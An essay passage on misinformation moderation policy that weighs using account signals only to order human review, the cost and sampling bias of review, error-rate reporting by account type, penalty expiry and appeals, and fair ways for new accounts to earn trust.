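The most useful safeguard is to use account signals only to decide which posts human reviewers see first. A post could then move up the queue because it came from a new account with 11 followers, but it couldn't be labelled or hidden for that reason. This might help an honest newcomer if a reviewer quickly confirmed the post and the platform then showed it more widely. Xiao and Mayer note that moderation is still heavily manual, so this would be a smaller change than it might seem.

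Human review is expensive, though. If a platform sends reviewers 50,000 posts a day and each takes three minutes, the work takes 2,500 hours a day, or more than 400 people reviewing for six hours each. False posts also keep spreading while they await review.

Checking some accounts more often than others distorts their records. If reviewers check half of all posts from new accounts and a twentieth of those from established ones, they will find ten times as many falsehoods per post published among new accounts, even when both groups are equally accurate. Reviewers can correct for this by also checking a random sample of posts from every kind of account, but they will spend much of that time reading posts that are true.

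The same sample would let a platform report error rates by account type. Article 15 of the Act requires yearly reports on the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, but it doesn't require separate figures for new and established accounts. Measuring a false positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 true posts, so covering four types of account in five languages would take about 22,000. Publishing the results would also show deceivers which types of account get falsehoods past the detector most easily.

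Penalties should expire, so that a person who shared a false story at 17 isn't still penalized for it at 25. But a patient offender can wait for a penalty to expire, just as they can wait for old posts to lose weight. Keeping serious, deliberate falsehoods on record for longer would reduce this problem, but reviewers would then have to judge whether the person knew the story was false.

A penalty that the platform overturns on appeal should disappear from the record immediately. The Act requires platforms to reverse wrongful decisions but doesn't mention scores calculated from them. Removing the effect of one mistake may mean recalculating the account's record and retraining any model that used the label, which is slow for a large system.

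New accounts also need a way to earn trust that doesn't depend on already having an audience. A platform could check ten randomly chosen posts from each new account and lift any extra suspicion if they were all accurate. Deceivers would pass by posting accurately for a few weeks, so the platform should treat accounts that pass as neutral and not give them extra trust. The checks would also be harder to provide in some places. Neumann and colleagues cite figures of 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 19 per billion in Asia, so an honest newcomer in Dhaka might wait much longer for a check than one in Denver.

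Someone who opens an account during a flood can't wait for ten checks anywhere. To help that person, the platform would have to pay reviewers who speak the language and know the area to be on call when the first post arrives, at any hour.
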